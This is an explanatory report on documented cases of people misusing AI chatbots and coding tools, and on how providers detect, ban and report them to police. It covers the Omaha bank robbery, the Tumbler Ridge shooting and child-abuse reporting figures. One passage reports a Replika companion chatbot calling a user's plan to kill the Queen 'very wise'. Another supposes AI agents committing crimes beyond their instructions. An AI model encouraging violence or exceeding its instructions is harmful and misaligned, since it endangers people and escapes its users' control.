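# Documented AI misuse cases and whether the perpetrators were held to account

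## What AI misuse means here, and what counts as being held to account

AI misuse is a person's use of an artificial intelligence system to cause, prepare or conceal serious harm. Most of these systems are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer written requests. Others generate images, voices or computer code. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have used such tools to plan attacks, commit fraud, break into computers, make sexual images of children and run covert propaganda. Some of these people are now in prison. For others, the only known consequence is losing their account with the provider, the company that runs the AI service and holds the user's chat records.

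Deron Lewis-Payne, 23, robbed a bank in Omaha, Nebraska, at gunpoint on 10 February 2026 and left with about $9,175. Investigators later found on his phone that he had asked ChatGPT about police response times, how to repair a handgun and how to get ammunition as a convicted felon, according to Pulse's *American man uses ChatGPT to plan bank robbery*. He pleaded guilty, and on 13 August a federal judge sentenced him to 121 months in prison.

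In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that someone had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic closed the accounts, shared technical details with the authorities and gave the operator a code name, GTG-2002. It did not publish the operator's real name or announce an arrest.

According to Anthropic, the second offender had many more victims than the first. Lewis-Payne was caught because of the physical side of his crime. The bank's cameras filmed his bare face, and cameras nearby recorded his car and its number plate, the news agency dpa reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Gefängnisstrafe nach Überfall* (2026). He ran when he saw police near his home, dropping a bundle of cash. After his arrest he denied the robbery but let investigators look through his phone. ChatGPT became part of the case only then. As far as the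 press accounts show, OpenAI played no part in catching him.

### Where misuse begins and ends

The definition depends on a person's purpose. It covers a fraudster who clones a voice to ask for a bank transfer, as well as someone who only uses AI to look up response times beforehand or to ask afterwards how to get rid of evidence. "Serious harm" is broader than crime. A covert campaign to sway opinion under false identities can do damage in a country where no law forbids it, and prosecutors there may have no charge to bring even if they know who ran it.

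A question to a chatbot counts as misuse here only if something else, such as a stated plan or an act outside the chat, shows what the person intended. Novelists and bank clerks also have legitimate reasons to ask how quickly the police arrive.

The definition excludes cases in which the software went beyond its instructions. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, imagines AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) hiring people through gig-work sites. In one scenario, the user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. The user did not foresee the crime, the developer could not have predicted it, and no court can try the software. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. In another scenario, the user orders the crime from the start, and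 a team of agents hires human helpers who may not know what they are part of. That is misuse because a person intended the crime, no matter how many agents and helpers were involved. Krook's remaining scenario is harder to classify because the user is anonymous, so nobody can establish whether the user intended the crime.

### How much the AI contributed

"Used ChatGPT" can describe a crime that depended on the software or one that would have happened the same way without it. Asking how a crime would have differed without the AI helps to separate three degrees of involvement.

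- **Central work.** The AI's output was the instrument of the harm: the forged voice on the telephone, the sexual image, the code that copied the victim's files. Without it, the offender would have needed another tool or a skilled accomplice. The extortion that Anthropic described belongs here, if its account is right.
- **Advice.** The person did the harm by other means, after asking the AI how to prepare, carry out or hide it.
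- **Incidental use.** The person used AI at some point around the crime, and nothing suggests that the crime would have gone differently otherwise.

Lewis-Payne's case counts as advice, though it is a rather weak example. His questions bore directly on the robbery, but the press accounts do not report the answers he received, whether he ever repaired the gun, or whether what he read about response times changed his plan. *Bank Robber Uses ChatGPT to Plan Crime, Receives Prison Sentence* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, goes much further and calls ChatGPT's role "pivotal". That text is labelled as AI-generated, and the known facts hardly support it. Lewis-Payne robbed a bank with a pistol and no mask, and left a trail that included, according to Pulse, his red sandals and the rust spots on his car.

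The Florida television station WKMG reported in *Florida man Googles 'how to rob a bank,' proceeds to rob bank* (2017) that a 26-year-old had allegedly googled how to rob a bank before robbing one, and that he admitted both the search and the robbery. Nobody treated this as a new category of search-engine crime. If he had typed the same words into a chatbot, the case would be incidental use, or very thin advice.

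It will often be unclear which of those two degrees applies, because investigators seldom need to establish what would have happened without the AI. A chat log can give them good evidence of planning even if the chatbot's replies were useless. In *FALC*, a study of the traces AI systems leave for criminal investigators, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) treat AI as a possible tool, target or source of evidence in a crime. They object to an earlier definition of AI forensics that covered only failures of AI systems, because a system that worked as designed may still have helped a criminal or recorded what he asked. In Omaha, the chats probably helped the prosecution more than they helped the robber, though the cameras had already provided most of the evidence.

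### What the charge is, and whether AI lengthens the sentence

Lewis-Payne was convicted of bank robbery and of brandishing a firearm during a crime of violence. None of the charges was for using a chatbot, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis : 121 mois de prison pour avoir utilisé ChatGPT pour un braquage* (2026) points out, despite its headline. Prosecutors normally charge the underlying crime, such as murder, fraud or computer intrusion, and present the AI use as part of how the defendant committed it.

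Lisa Monaco, then second in command at the US Justice Department, defended that approach in a February 2024 speech at Oxford, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*. "Identity theft using AI is still identity theft," she said. She borrowed the argument from Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge who in 1996 opposed a separate body of law for the internet. Easterbrook observed that courts had decided many cases about horse sales, horse racing and people kicked by horses, and said it would be a mistake to collect them into a "Law of the Horse".

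The defendant is always a human being because, as Krook explains, an AI system has no legal personhood, no capacity to act and no guilty mind under current law. He gives the example of an English case in which Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan very wise. Police arrested Chail carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and in 2023 the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook thinks a human friend who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts accept very slight encouragement as enough. The judge reached no conclusion about the chatbot's culpability and did not dwell on the liability of the company that ran it. Only Chail was held to account, and one of the offences he admitted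 was under the Treason Act of 1842.

The main exceptions concern sexual images, where some legislatures have created offences that expressly cover AI-made pictures. Krook proposes going further, making it a crime for users to knowingly bypass an AI agent's built-in restrictions, to close gaps in the law that agents may create. Such an offence would not have been needed to convict a man who pointed a gun at two bank tellers.

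Sentencing is different, because a judge can punish an existing crime more heavily for the way the offender committed it. In the same speech, Monaco compared AI to a firearm, which raises the penalty for a crime because it makes the crime more dangerous. She said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where they could for offences that the misuse of AI had made "significantly more dangerous", and that the department would ask for new rules if the existing ones fell short. Lawyers writing on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, complained that she had said little about how this would work in practice or whether federal courts would accept it. The department now keeps the speech in its archive, with a warning that the information may be out of date.

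The Omaha sentence tests her comparison directly, since the robber had both a gun and a chatbot. He received 84 months for the gun, which he must serve on top of 37 months for the robbery. Congress has set seven years as the minimum for brandishing a firearm in a violent crime, so the judge could not go lower, but it has set no minimum for consulting a chatbot. The judge may have weighed the planning when he settled on 37 months, though the published figures would not show that, and they list no part of the 121 months as a penalty for using AI.

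AI use is most likely to lengthen a sentence through the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow. In fraud cases the guidelines already increase the recommended penalty if the offender used "sophisticated means", roughly an unusually intricate way of committing or hiding the offence. For 2026 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, proposed letting judges consider whether the offender used "advanced or emerging technologies" in an unusual way. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, objected. It argued that extra punishment makes sense if the method made the crime worse or the criminal harder to catch, and that if the Commission had AI in mind, it should name AI and explain why AI makes the difference. Under that test, Lewis-Payne's chats would not have added to his punishment. The proposals as a whole might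 have either widened or narrowed the use of the increase. Sentencing Matters Substack's *The U.S. Sentencing Commission's Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments* predicted a narrower definition of sophisticated means, but one that could apply to more kinds of crime if the Commission moved it to the chapter of general adjustments.

The Commission has sent Congress the final *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which have an effective date of 1 November 2026. Even if they include the wording on emerging technologies, it was not yet in force when the judge sentenced Lewis-Payne. It remains unclear whether any American judge has added time for the use of AI itself, and the 2024 announcement is not evidence that one has.

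### The stages from a ban to a conviction

Being "held to account" can mean anything from having an account closed to serving a prison term. The stages below run from the least to the most serious, and the later ones are modeled on American federal law.

| Stage | Who acts | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The provider | Signs that the account broke the provider's rules; no proof of who the user is |
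| Identification | The provider, police or private investigators | Records that tie the account or the act to a real person, such as a payment, a telephone number, a device or camera footage |
| Attribution | A government, company or research group, in public | Whatever satisfies the body that publishes the finding; no common legal standard exists |
| Sanction or civil suit | A government agency, or a plaintiff in a civil court | For a sanction, the agency's own finding that the target meets the legal criteria; for a civil judgment, usually proof that the claim is more likely true than not |
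| Charge | A prosecutor, usually with a grand jury for serious crimes | Probable cause to believe that the person committed the offence |
| Custody | Police, and for a suspect abroad usually a foreign court and government as well | A lawful ground for arrest, and often a successful extradition request |
| Conviction | A judge or jury | A guilty plea, or proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Few cases go through every stage in order. Lewis-Payne went from camera footage to custody to a guilty plea in about six months, with no reported ban. Identification and attribution can also happen without each other. Police may know a suspect's name for a year without making it public, and a company may publicly attribute a campaign to a state without identifying anyone who worked on it.

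A ban ranks lowest because it is a business decision. A provider can close an account on suspicion alone, without any court finding, so some banned users will have done nothing wrong. The user gets no criminal record and pays no fine, and can often register again under another address, go to a competitor, or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account or a provider watching. Providers issue many bans, and a ban may interrupt a crime, but legal punishment requires a known person and a finding of guilt.

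In the cases near the top of the table, the obstacle is usually where the accused lives. An American grand jury hears only the prosecutor's side, so it can indict someone in Moscow or Pyongyang who never learns of the hearing, but federal courts do not begin a trial unless the defendant is present. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, and neither Russia nor China extradites its own citizens. An indictment of a person in one of those countries may therefore stand for decades without any court testing the evidence. The accused still risks arrest when travelling to a country that does extradite. But an indictment is only an accusation, and a defendant out of reach belongs in a different category from one in custody or on bail awaiting trial.

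Other cases end because prosecutors drop the charges, a jury acquits, or the attacker dies before trial. These outcomes need a separate count, because an attacker who died has not escaped justice in the way an unidentified one has, and an acquitted defendant has been tried and is not guilty in law.

This report calls a person's conduct "alleged" until there is a guilty plea or a verdict. This applies as much to a provider's claims about a banned user as to a prosecutor's claims about a defendant, and arguably more, since it may be that nobody outside the company has seen the evidence. Each case's status is what public sources showed up to 7 October 2026, unless an earlier date is given.

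## How providers find misuse and what a ban achieves

A ban usually begins with an automated check, because large chatbot services have too many conversations for staff to read them all. Providers pass some of the results to human reviewers, then decide whether to warn the user, suspend or close the account, or go to the police. They can miss misuse or mistake an innocent user for an abuser at any of these steps.

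### From an automated flag to a decision

Hash matching is the narrower of the two main automated checks. The software reduces an image to a short string of digits, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known child abuse images. It rarely flags innocent images, because it only flags those that match an image somebody has already examined. For the same reason, it misses new images, including those an AI model has just generated.

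A classifier, a program trained on examples of forbidden and permitted material to score each new text or image, can catch some of those. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such material. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that detects previously unknown images produced another 2,018. A year earlier, the company had described only hash matching. It describes using both methods on images that users upload to its own services.

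Classifiers also screen text, which is harder. The provider has to choose the score at which the classifier flags a conversation. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 100 out of 10 million conversations contain a real plan for violence, and that a classifier catches 99 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. It would raise about 10,100 flags, of which about one in a hundred would be correct. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless conversations but miss more of the real plans.

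Providers can also learn of misuse from other people. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining the company's own detection with reports from users. Such reports probably help less with a chatbot than on a social network, where a victim or bystander may see the offending post. The only person who can report a private chat is usually the one misusing the service.

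Human reviewers are supposed to separate real threats from false alarms. OpenAI's system flags conversations in which a user expresses an intent to harm someone, and reviewers can contact the police if they see an immediate risk of serious physical harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Reviewers have to work out what the user meant, because people also talk to ChatGPT about violence when they have seen something in the news, are writing fiction or are frightened, as OpenAI points out in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Reviewers can read earlier messages for context but normally can't check whether the user owns a gun or has visited the place they describe, so even a careful reviewer with the complete chat log can miss a real threat or mistake a harmless conversation for one.

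This step can also be too slow. If a flag waits in a queue for weeks, the user may finish the fraud or carry out the attack before a reviewer sees it, even if the classifier is accurate.

After review, Anthropic's possible responses include warning the user and suspending or terminating the account. It can also refuse a single request and leave the account open. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by three Anthropic employees, describes safeguards on the company's most capable models that block requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. Security professionals often need the same help as attackers, since both look for weaknesses in a network. Anthropic therefore runs a verification programme so that defenders can continue work the safeguards might otherwise block. The software may have trouble telling defenders outside the programme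 from criminals, who have every reason to pose as defenders.

### What the ban figures count

Anthropic publishes the number of account bans, appeals and reversals for each half-year. OpenAI had no comparable public table as of June 2026, according to *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page by No AI Lockout, which campaigns for people who have lost accounts. The figures below come from Anthropic's transparency pages published in February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from the rounded totals.

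| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the last row, bans are up almost eightfold in six months and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either increase on its page. Misuse may have grown, or the company may have started to detect more of it. It may also have begun closing large batches of accounts for reasons largely unrelated to serious harm. The higher rate of reversals could mean that bans were less precisely targeted and caught more innocent users, or that the appeals team became more lenient.

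At that volume, humans cannot have examined most of the accounts individually. The total is about 63,000 bans a day. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, Anthropic would need about 650 people working eight-hour days, weekends included. Software must be making most of these decisions, unless staff close linked accounts in bulk. For many users, an appeal may be the first time a person considers their case. To appeal, they have to log in to the banned account and fill out a form.

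The reversals give only a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans the wrong person. About 3.5 per cent of the bans in the latest period led to an appeal. The 42,000 reversals would cover nearly all the mistakes if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, but there would be about 1.2 million mistakes if those users were wronged as often as the ones who appealed. Neither assumption is very plausible, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, while plenty of innocent people will have opened an account elsewhere instead. The appeals team can also make mistakes, and some reversals may concern bans from an earlier period.

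Most of these bans probably do not involve a crime. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so outsiders cannot calculate the share, but the grounds for a ban are broad. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from a location where Claude is not offered. A user can therefore lose an account without having asked Claude for anything harmful. The company's transparency pages mentioned only the usage policy as a ground in 2025 and had added the terms of service and regional restrictions by January 2026, so the rows of the table may count somewhat different things.

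The child safety figures also suggest that serious crime may make up a small share of bans. Even if each of the 15,079 reports to NCMEC concerned a different banned account, they would represent little more than one in a thousand of the 11.4 million bans. Other serious offences would add to that, but they would have to be far more common to make up a large share.

The table also counts accounts, not people. One person can add a thousand bans to the total by registering a thousand spam accounts, or by opening a new account after each ban. A rise in bans may therefore be partly due to earlier bans failing to keep people out.

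### The 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

Guru and her colleagues analysed a much smaller group of accounts, about which Anthropic knew far more. The company had banned these 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its usage policy's rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards had found some of them, and Anthropic's threat intelligence team had found others.

For each account, they summarised what the user had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They chose accounts with enough detail for this matching and left out others that Anthropic had investigated and banned in the same year. The selection probably favours users who did a lot or whose actions were especially revealing. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The percentages for these 832 accounts may therefore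 not hold for everyone who misuses Claude to hack.

Most of the users were preparing attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 accounts, or 67 per cent, used AI to write malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a network the attacker has already entered. The two groups can overlap.

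Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. The share of all accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the harm that the user caused or could have caused. If Anthropic multiplied the three numbers instead, a zero for any one of them would make the total zero, and the company wants to notice a person who has built working malware even if no victim has turned up. It also wants to notice a beginner who produces dangerous attack code by accident, because the episode can help people improve the safeguards even though the user had no criminal intent.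 A high score does not prove a crime, and Anthropic did not design it to. A prosecutor would usually need to show intent, and often a victim as well.

Guru and colleagues do not say what happened to the people behind the accounts. They removed identifying details from the data and report no arrests, charges or convictions. They use "accounts" and "actors" almost interchangeably, so there could well be fewer than 832 individuals. The one operator they discuss at any length ran an espionage campaign and appears only under the code name GTG-1002.

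On the public evidence, nearly all of these users belong in the "banned only" category. Police could have arrested a few of them for the same attacks without anyone publicly connecting the defendants to closed Claude accounts. Because the data are anonymous, outsiders cannot check by searching court records for the users' names.

### What a ban stops, and what it leaves alone

How much a ban achieves depends largely on when it comes. Closing an account mid-attack takes help away from an attacker who is relying on Claude to find a way through a company's network, but it doesn't remove malware that an attacker got from Claude and saved a week earlier. The study suggests that the malware case may be more common, since many more accounts wrote malware than moved through networks. Guru and colleagues do not report how long the accounts had been active before Anthropic closed them, or whether any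 attack failed as a result.

A ban also doesn't necessarily lock the user out completely. According to Anthropic's help page, people whose Claude accounts the company has banned for violating its usage policy can still log in to export their data or delete the account. This is fair to customers banned by mistake, who might otherwise lose years of work. It also lets a fraudster retrieve any plans stored in the account, although they could have copied them at any time before the ban.

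A banned user can also return with a new account. OpenAI sent the future Tumbler Ridge school attacker a ban notice in June 2025, but she soon opened a second account and used it for the next eight months, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026). Cases like hers are one reason for identity checks on suspicious accounts.

A ban notice may also warn the user that the provider has noticed something, and a cautious criminal may respond by wiping a laptop, dropping a phone number or moving to an open-weight model. If the provider instead leaves the account open and alerts the police, investigators might have time to identify the user. This is the best argument for delaying a ban, but it applies only if somebody is investigating, because otherwise the delay helps only the criminal.

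Delaying a ban also puts more people at risk. An extortionist who keeps access for another week can attack more organisations, with help from a provider that now knows what the account is for. A provider can close an account and still keep its records for the police, so a quick ban need not destroy evidence. Closing the account quickly seems the right default for the great majority of bans, where no criminal case is likely. The exception would be a case in which police are already close to identifying a dangerous person, can monitor the account in the meantime, and ask the provider for a short delay.

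### Sharing what a banned account reveals

A banned user can move to a competitor, so security teams share indicators. These are technical traces of an attacker, such as a server address, the fingerprint of a malicious file or an email account. Another AI provider can search its records for them and perhaps find the user's other accounts. A bank or hospital can block the server before anyone attacks from it.

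Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic shares technical indicators, descriptions of attackers' methods and investigative findings with partners in government and industry "on an ongoing basis". They do not name the government partners or give an example of this sharing leading to a ban elsewhere or an arrest. Anthropic also gave some of the results from the 832 accounts to Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. Those results can show defenders which methods are becoming common, but they are anonymous totals, so another provider cannot use them to recognise a particular user.

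Indicators can quickly stop being useful, because an attacker can rent a new server or alter a file in minutes. They also tend to identify equipment rather than its owner. If two companies find the same server address in their logs, they have good reason to think that one operator used both services, but they may still not know who it is. Identifying the operator usually requires the hosting company's customer records or payment records, and the provider that issued the ban has no power to demand either.

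## How providers report users to the police

Police can demand customer and payment records that a provider cannot get, but someone first has to tell them about the user. American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it on their services. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, the provider decides whether to contact the police. OpenAI filed 126,597 child abuse reports in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, it referred a little over 200 cases of possible violence to the authorities.

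### The duty to report child abuse material

The duty comes from section 2258A of Title 18, the main federal criminal code. A provider must file a report as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an offence, such as a user uploading an abuse image. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone approaches a child over the internet for sex.

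According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, the law does not require providers to monitor or scan users' activity for any of this. It fines those that knowingly fail to report what they have found, up to $850,000 for a first offence if the service has at least 100 million monthly users and up to $600,000 if it is smaller. A company that never checks its users' uploads will therefore have little to report and will not be breaking the law. More than 2,000 companies have registered to use the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent it any reports in 2025.

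The law also gives providers more discretion over crimes that have not happened yet. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires them to report apparent offences involving abuse material but lets them choose whether to report those that someone seems to be planning.

The statute lets the provider decide what to include in a report. The items it lists include the user's email and internet addresses, the time of the upload, a location, the images and the complete conversation. OpenAI says its reports may include information about the user and the child, as well as the illegal content. The provider must then keep the reported material for a year, which gives police time to ask for more.

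According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, its child safety team reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads of it, and immediately bans the accounts. A user can therefore be reported to NCMEC's CyberTipline for a prompt that ChatGPT refused. If the team sees signs that someone is still abusing a child, it investigates further and sends NCMEC a supplemental report.

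In November 2026 the company added a milder first response. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, ChatGPT removes the conversation, pauses the user's access for 24 hours and points to services that help people control such behaviour. After repeated violations, OpenAI can close the account and report the user to the police. It is unclear how this fits with a policy of reporting every request and banning the user at once. Perhaps OpenAI means the pause for vaguer or borderline requests. The company is still legally required to report abuse material it knows about, even if it has warned the user.

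### From NCMEC to a police force

NCMEC is a private non-profit organisation and cannot arrest anyone. Its analysts label the files they receive with details such as the child's estimated age and any signs of violence. Hash matching identifies files that analysts have already labelled, so they can concentrate on new ones. NCMEC then tries to work out where the offence took place and sends the report to the police there. In the United States, the report often goes to an Internet Crimes Against Children task force, a regional unit that specialises in such cases. But 77 per cent of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the country, and NCMEC passes reports to police in 170 countries and territories.

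Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, NCMEC marked about 53,000 (roughly one in 400) as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. It classed more than 4.5 million as "informational", either because the company had provided too little information or because the image had already circulated widely.

More than a tenth of the reports from companies contained too little information to show where the offence happened. Federal police can still read such a report, but NCMEC has no local force to send it to. NCMEC published a list of companies that left out this information in more than half their reports. Several run AI services, including Amazon AI Services, X.AI (which makes the Grok chatbot), Character Technologies (companion chatbots) and Invoke AI (image-generation software). NCMEC says that reports from Amazon and X.AI improved considerably in early 2026. OpenAI is not on the list,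 which suggests that NCMEC could find a location for at least half of OpenAI's reports.

### Why there are more reports than offenders

The table compares OpenAI's figures for the first half of each year. The 2024 figures come from TechStory, the 2025 figures from OpenAI's half-yearly report, and the latest from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| January to June | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
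|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports from OpenAI grew 79-fold, while the amount of content reported grew 23-fold. The average report went from more than three images or videos to about one, so OpenAI may have begun to file a separate report for each item, which would explain part of the increase in reports. TechStory also attributes the growth to more users and to OpenAI's spending on this work in the second half of 2024. The 69 per cent rise in the following year is probably a better guide to the rate of growth, though it too could reflect better detection.

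OpenAI warns that it may file several reports about the same user or the same image. A user who uploads an image on three different days can be the subject of three reports, or more if OpenAI sends a supplement, and the same image can turn up in several accounts. The 126,597 reports therefore probably concern far fewer people, but OpenAI does not publish the number of users behind them, and nobody outside the company can calculate it. A report is only a suspicion, which the police still have to check. The later section on outcomes covers how many reports end in an arrest.

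National totals for AI-related reports are even harder to interpret. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of them after scanning data for training AI models, and they contained nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. In NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), the rest break down as follows:

- more than 145,000 reports of people using AI tools to alter abuse files without a text prompt
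- more than 133,000 in which the company did not explain how AI was involved
- more than 30,000 of people trying to make abuse images by uploading pictures and writing prompts
- more than 12,000 about abuse images in training data
- more than 7,000 of people generating or possessing AI-made abuse images
- about 3,000 of other kinds, such as grooming through chat.

So about 182,000 of the 1.5 million reports, or one in eight, describe someone possessing, making, altering or trying to make such images with AI. Part of the confusion comes from a checkbox on the reporting form labelled "Generative AI". According to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, interviews with AI companies, other platforms and NCMEC showed that companies tick it for different reasons.

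Poor reports also waste police time, because someone has to open each one before deciding that it is useless. In an article on Senator Chuck Grassley's criticism of Amazon and other companies, The Washington Times (2026) reported that false positives overwhelm investigators, who then chase bogus leads.

### Reporting a threat is voluntary

No similar federal law requires a provider to report a user who talks about killing someone. Section 2702 of Title 18, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids companies that carry or store people's communications from voluntarily giving the contents to the government. A provider may do so if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress wrote the act with email and telephone companies in mind, and it is unclear how far it applies to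 a chatbot, where the company's own software is the other party to the conversation. If the act does apply, this exception lets a provider report a threat without requiring it to. The exception also covers emergency disclosures that the police request.

Each provider therefore sets its own threshold. OpenAI has had to explain its own in some detail because of the Tumbler Ridge case. In its April 2026 statement on community safety, the company promised to notify police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers pass the more serious cases to a smaller group, which assesses the risk with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI does not report most of its bans for violence to police.

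OpenAI did not define "imminent" or "credible" in that statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether a plan for next month would qualify. In *Too Little, Too Late*, Harrison Dupré dismissed the post as a series of "unobjectionable commitments".

The threshold for reporting users to the police concerns harm to other people. In 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

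### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a former student at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She had repeatedly asked about gun violence, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, an account of testimony at a British public inquiry. Human reviewers found that she had broken the rules, and OpenAI closed the account. Staff debated alerting the Canadian police, as The Decoder reported, but the company decided against it. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told the inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgement calls.

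On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including students and members of her own family, and then herself.

OpenAI learned of her second account only after her name became public. Its system for catching banned users who return had not detected her. The company then reported the second account to the police.

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence. She explained that in June 2025 the reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit an attack without mentioning its target, means and timing in a conversation. She wrote that the company would have referred the account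 under the new criteria.

Under the old threshold, users who were vague about their plans seem to have been less likely to be reported. Someone who named a school, a weapon and a date would have met it, but someone just as dangerous who left out the date might not have. The new threshold requires evidence of risk rather than evidence of planning, so reviewers can act on incomplete information. They also have to rely more on their own judgement, which is presumably why OpenAI brought in behavioural experts.

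O'Leary wrote that the work with those experts had begun "several months ago", which probably means before the killings. If the new criteria were already in use by then, a second review of accounts banned for violence in 2025 might have alerted the police to Van Rootselaar in time. O'Leary does not mention any such review. It would have taken fairly little work, since reviewers had already identified those accounts.

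Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months to intervene, but they would have needed legal grounds to do so, and as far as OpenAI could tell, the person had no definite plan. A lower threshold for referral also would not have helped with the second account if OpenAI never noticed who was using it.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the scores at which the automated system flags violence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community, according to 512 Pixels' *Sam Altman Apologizes to British Columbia Community*. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI and Altman, and alleges that the company never delivered the promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge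 Shooting* (2026).

### What the referrals have led to

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to an arrest or a charge, or whether the total was higher or lower than in earlier quarters.

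The figure is small next to the child abuse reports, which averaged about 63,000 a quarter in the first half of the year. But the two are hard to compare, because software can match a known abuse image with near certainty, while a threat referral requires a person to read a conversation and guess what the user will do.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that the referrals work. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Rijo takes the details from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, so they are third-hand. Over two months, the man allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic ankle tag and an order to stay away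 from his son.

The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed and not what ChatGPT replied. The replies could matter a great deal to the defence, because a request to describe a killing looks different if the chatbot was helping to write a story or raised the subject itself. If the lawyer is right, OpenAI left out replies that it held and could easily have sent.

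A child may be alive because someone at OpenAI read those messages and acted. The man may also have spent nearly two months in jail over words he would never have acted on. The published facts fit both accounts. This report classifies him as having been in custody, with the allegations against him unproven.

The referral also cannot be one of the 200 in OpenAI's figure, because it must have come before the third quarter began. Counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the arrest around 20 June.

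OpenAI's other example, as Rijo notes, is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach that the Florida television station WPBF covered. Cyberstalking can involve threats of violence without a plan for an attack. Head Topics describes all 200 referrals as concerning "credible and imminent attack planning", which goes further than OpenAI's own post. The 200 may be a mix of planned attacks, threats against former partners and cases that local police closed after one visit.

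OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report covering the second half of 2026. It has not committed to publishing the outcomes of its referrals to the police. Without those, outsiders still won't know how often the people it referred were real attackers. To publish outcomes, OpenAI would need the police to tell it what happened, and they may not always be willing to.

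### Where to set the threshold

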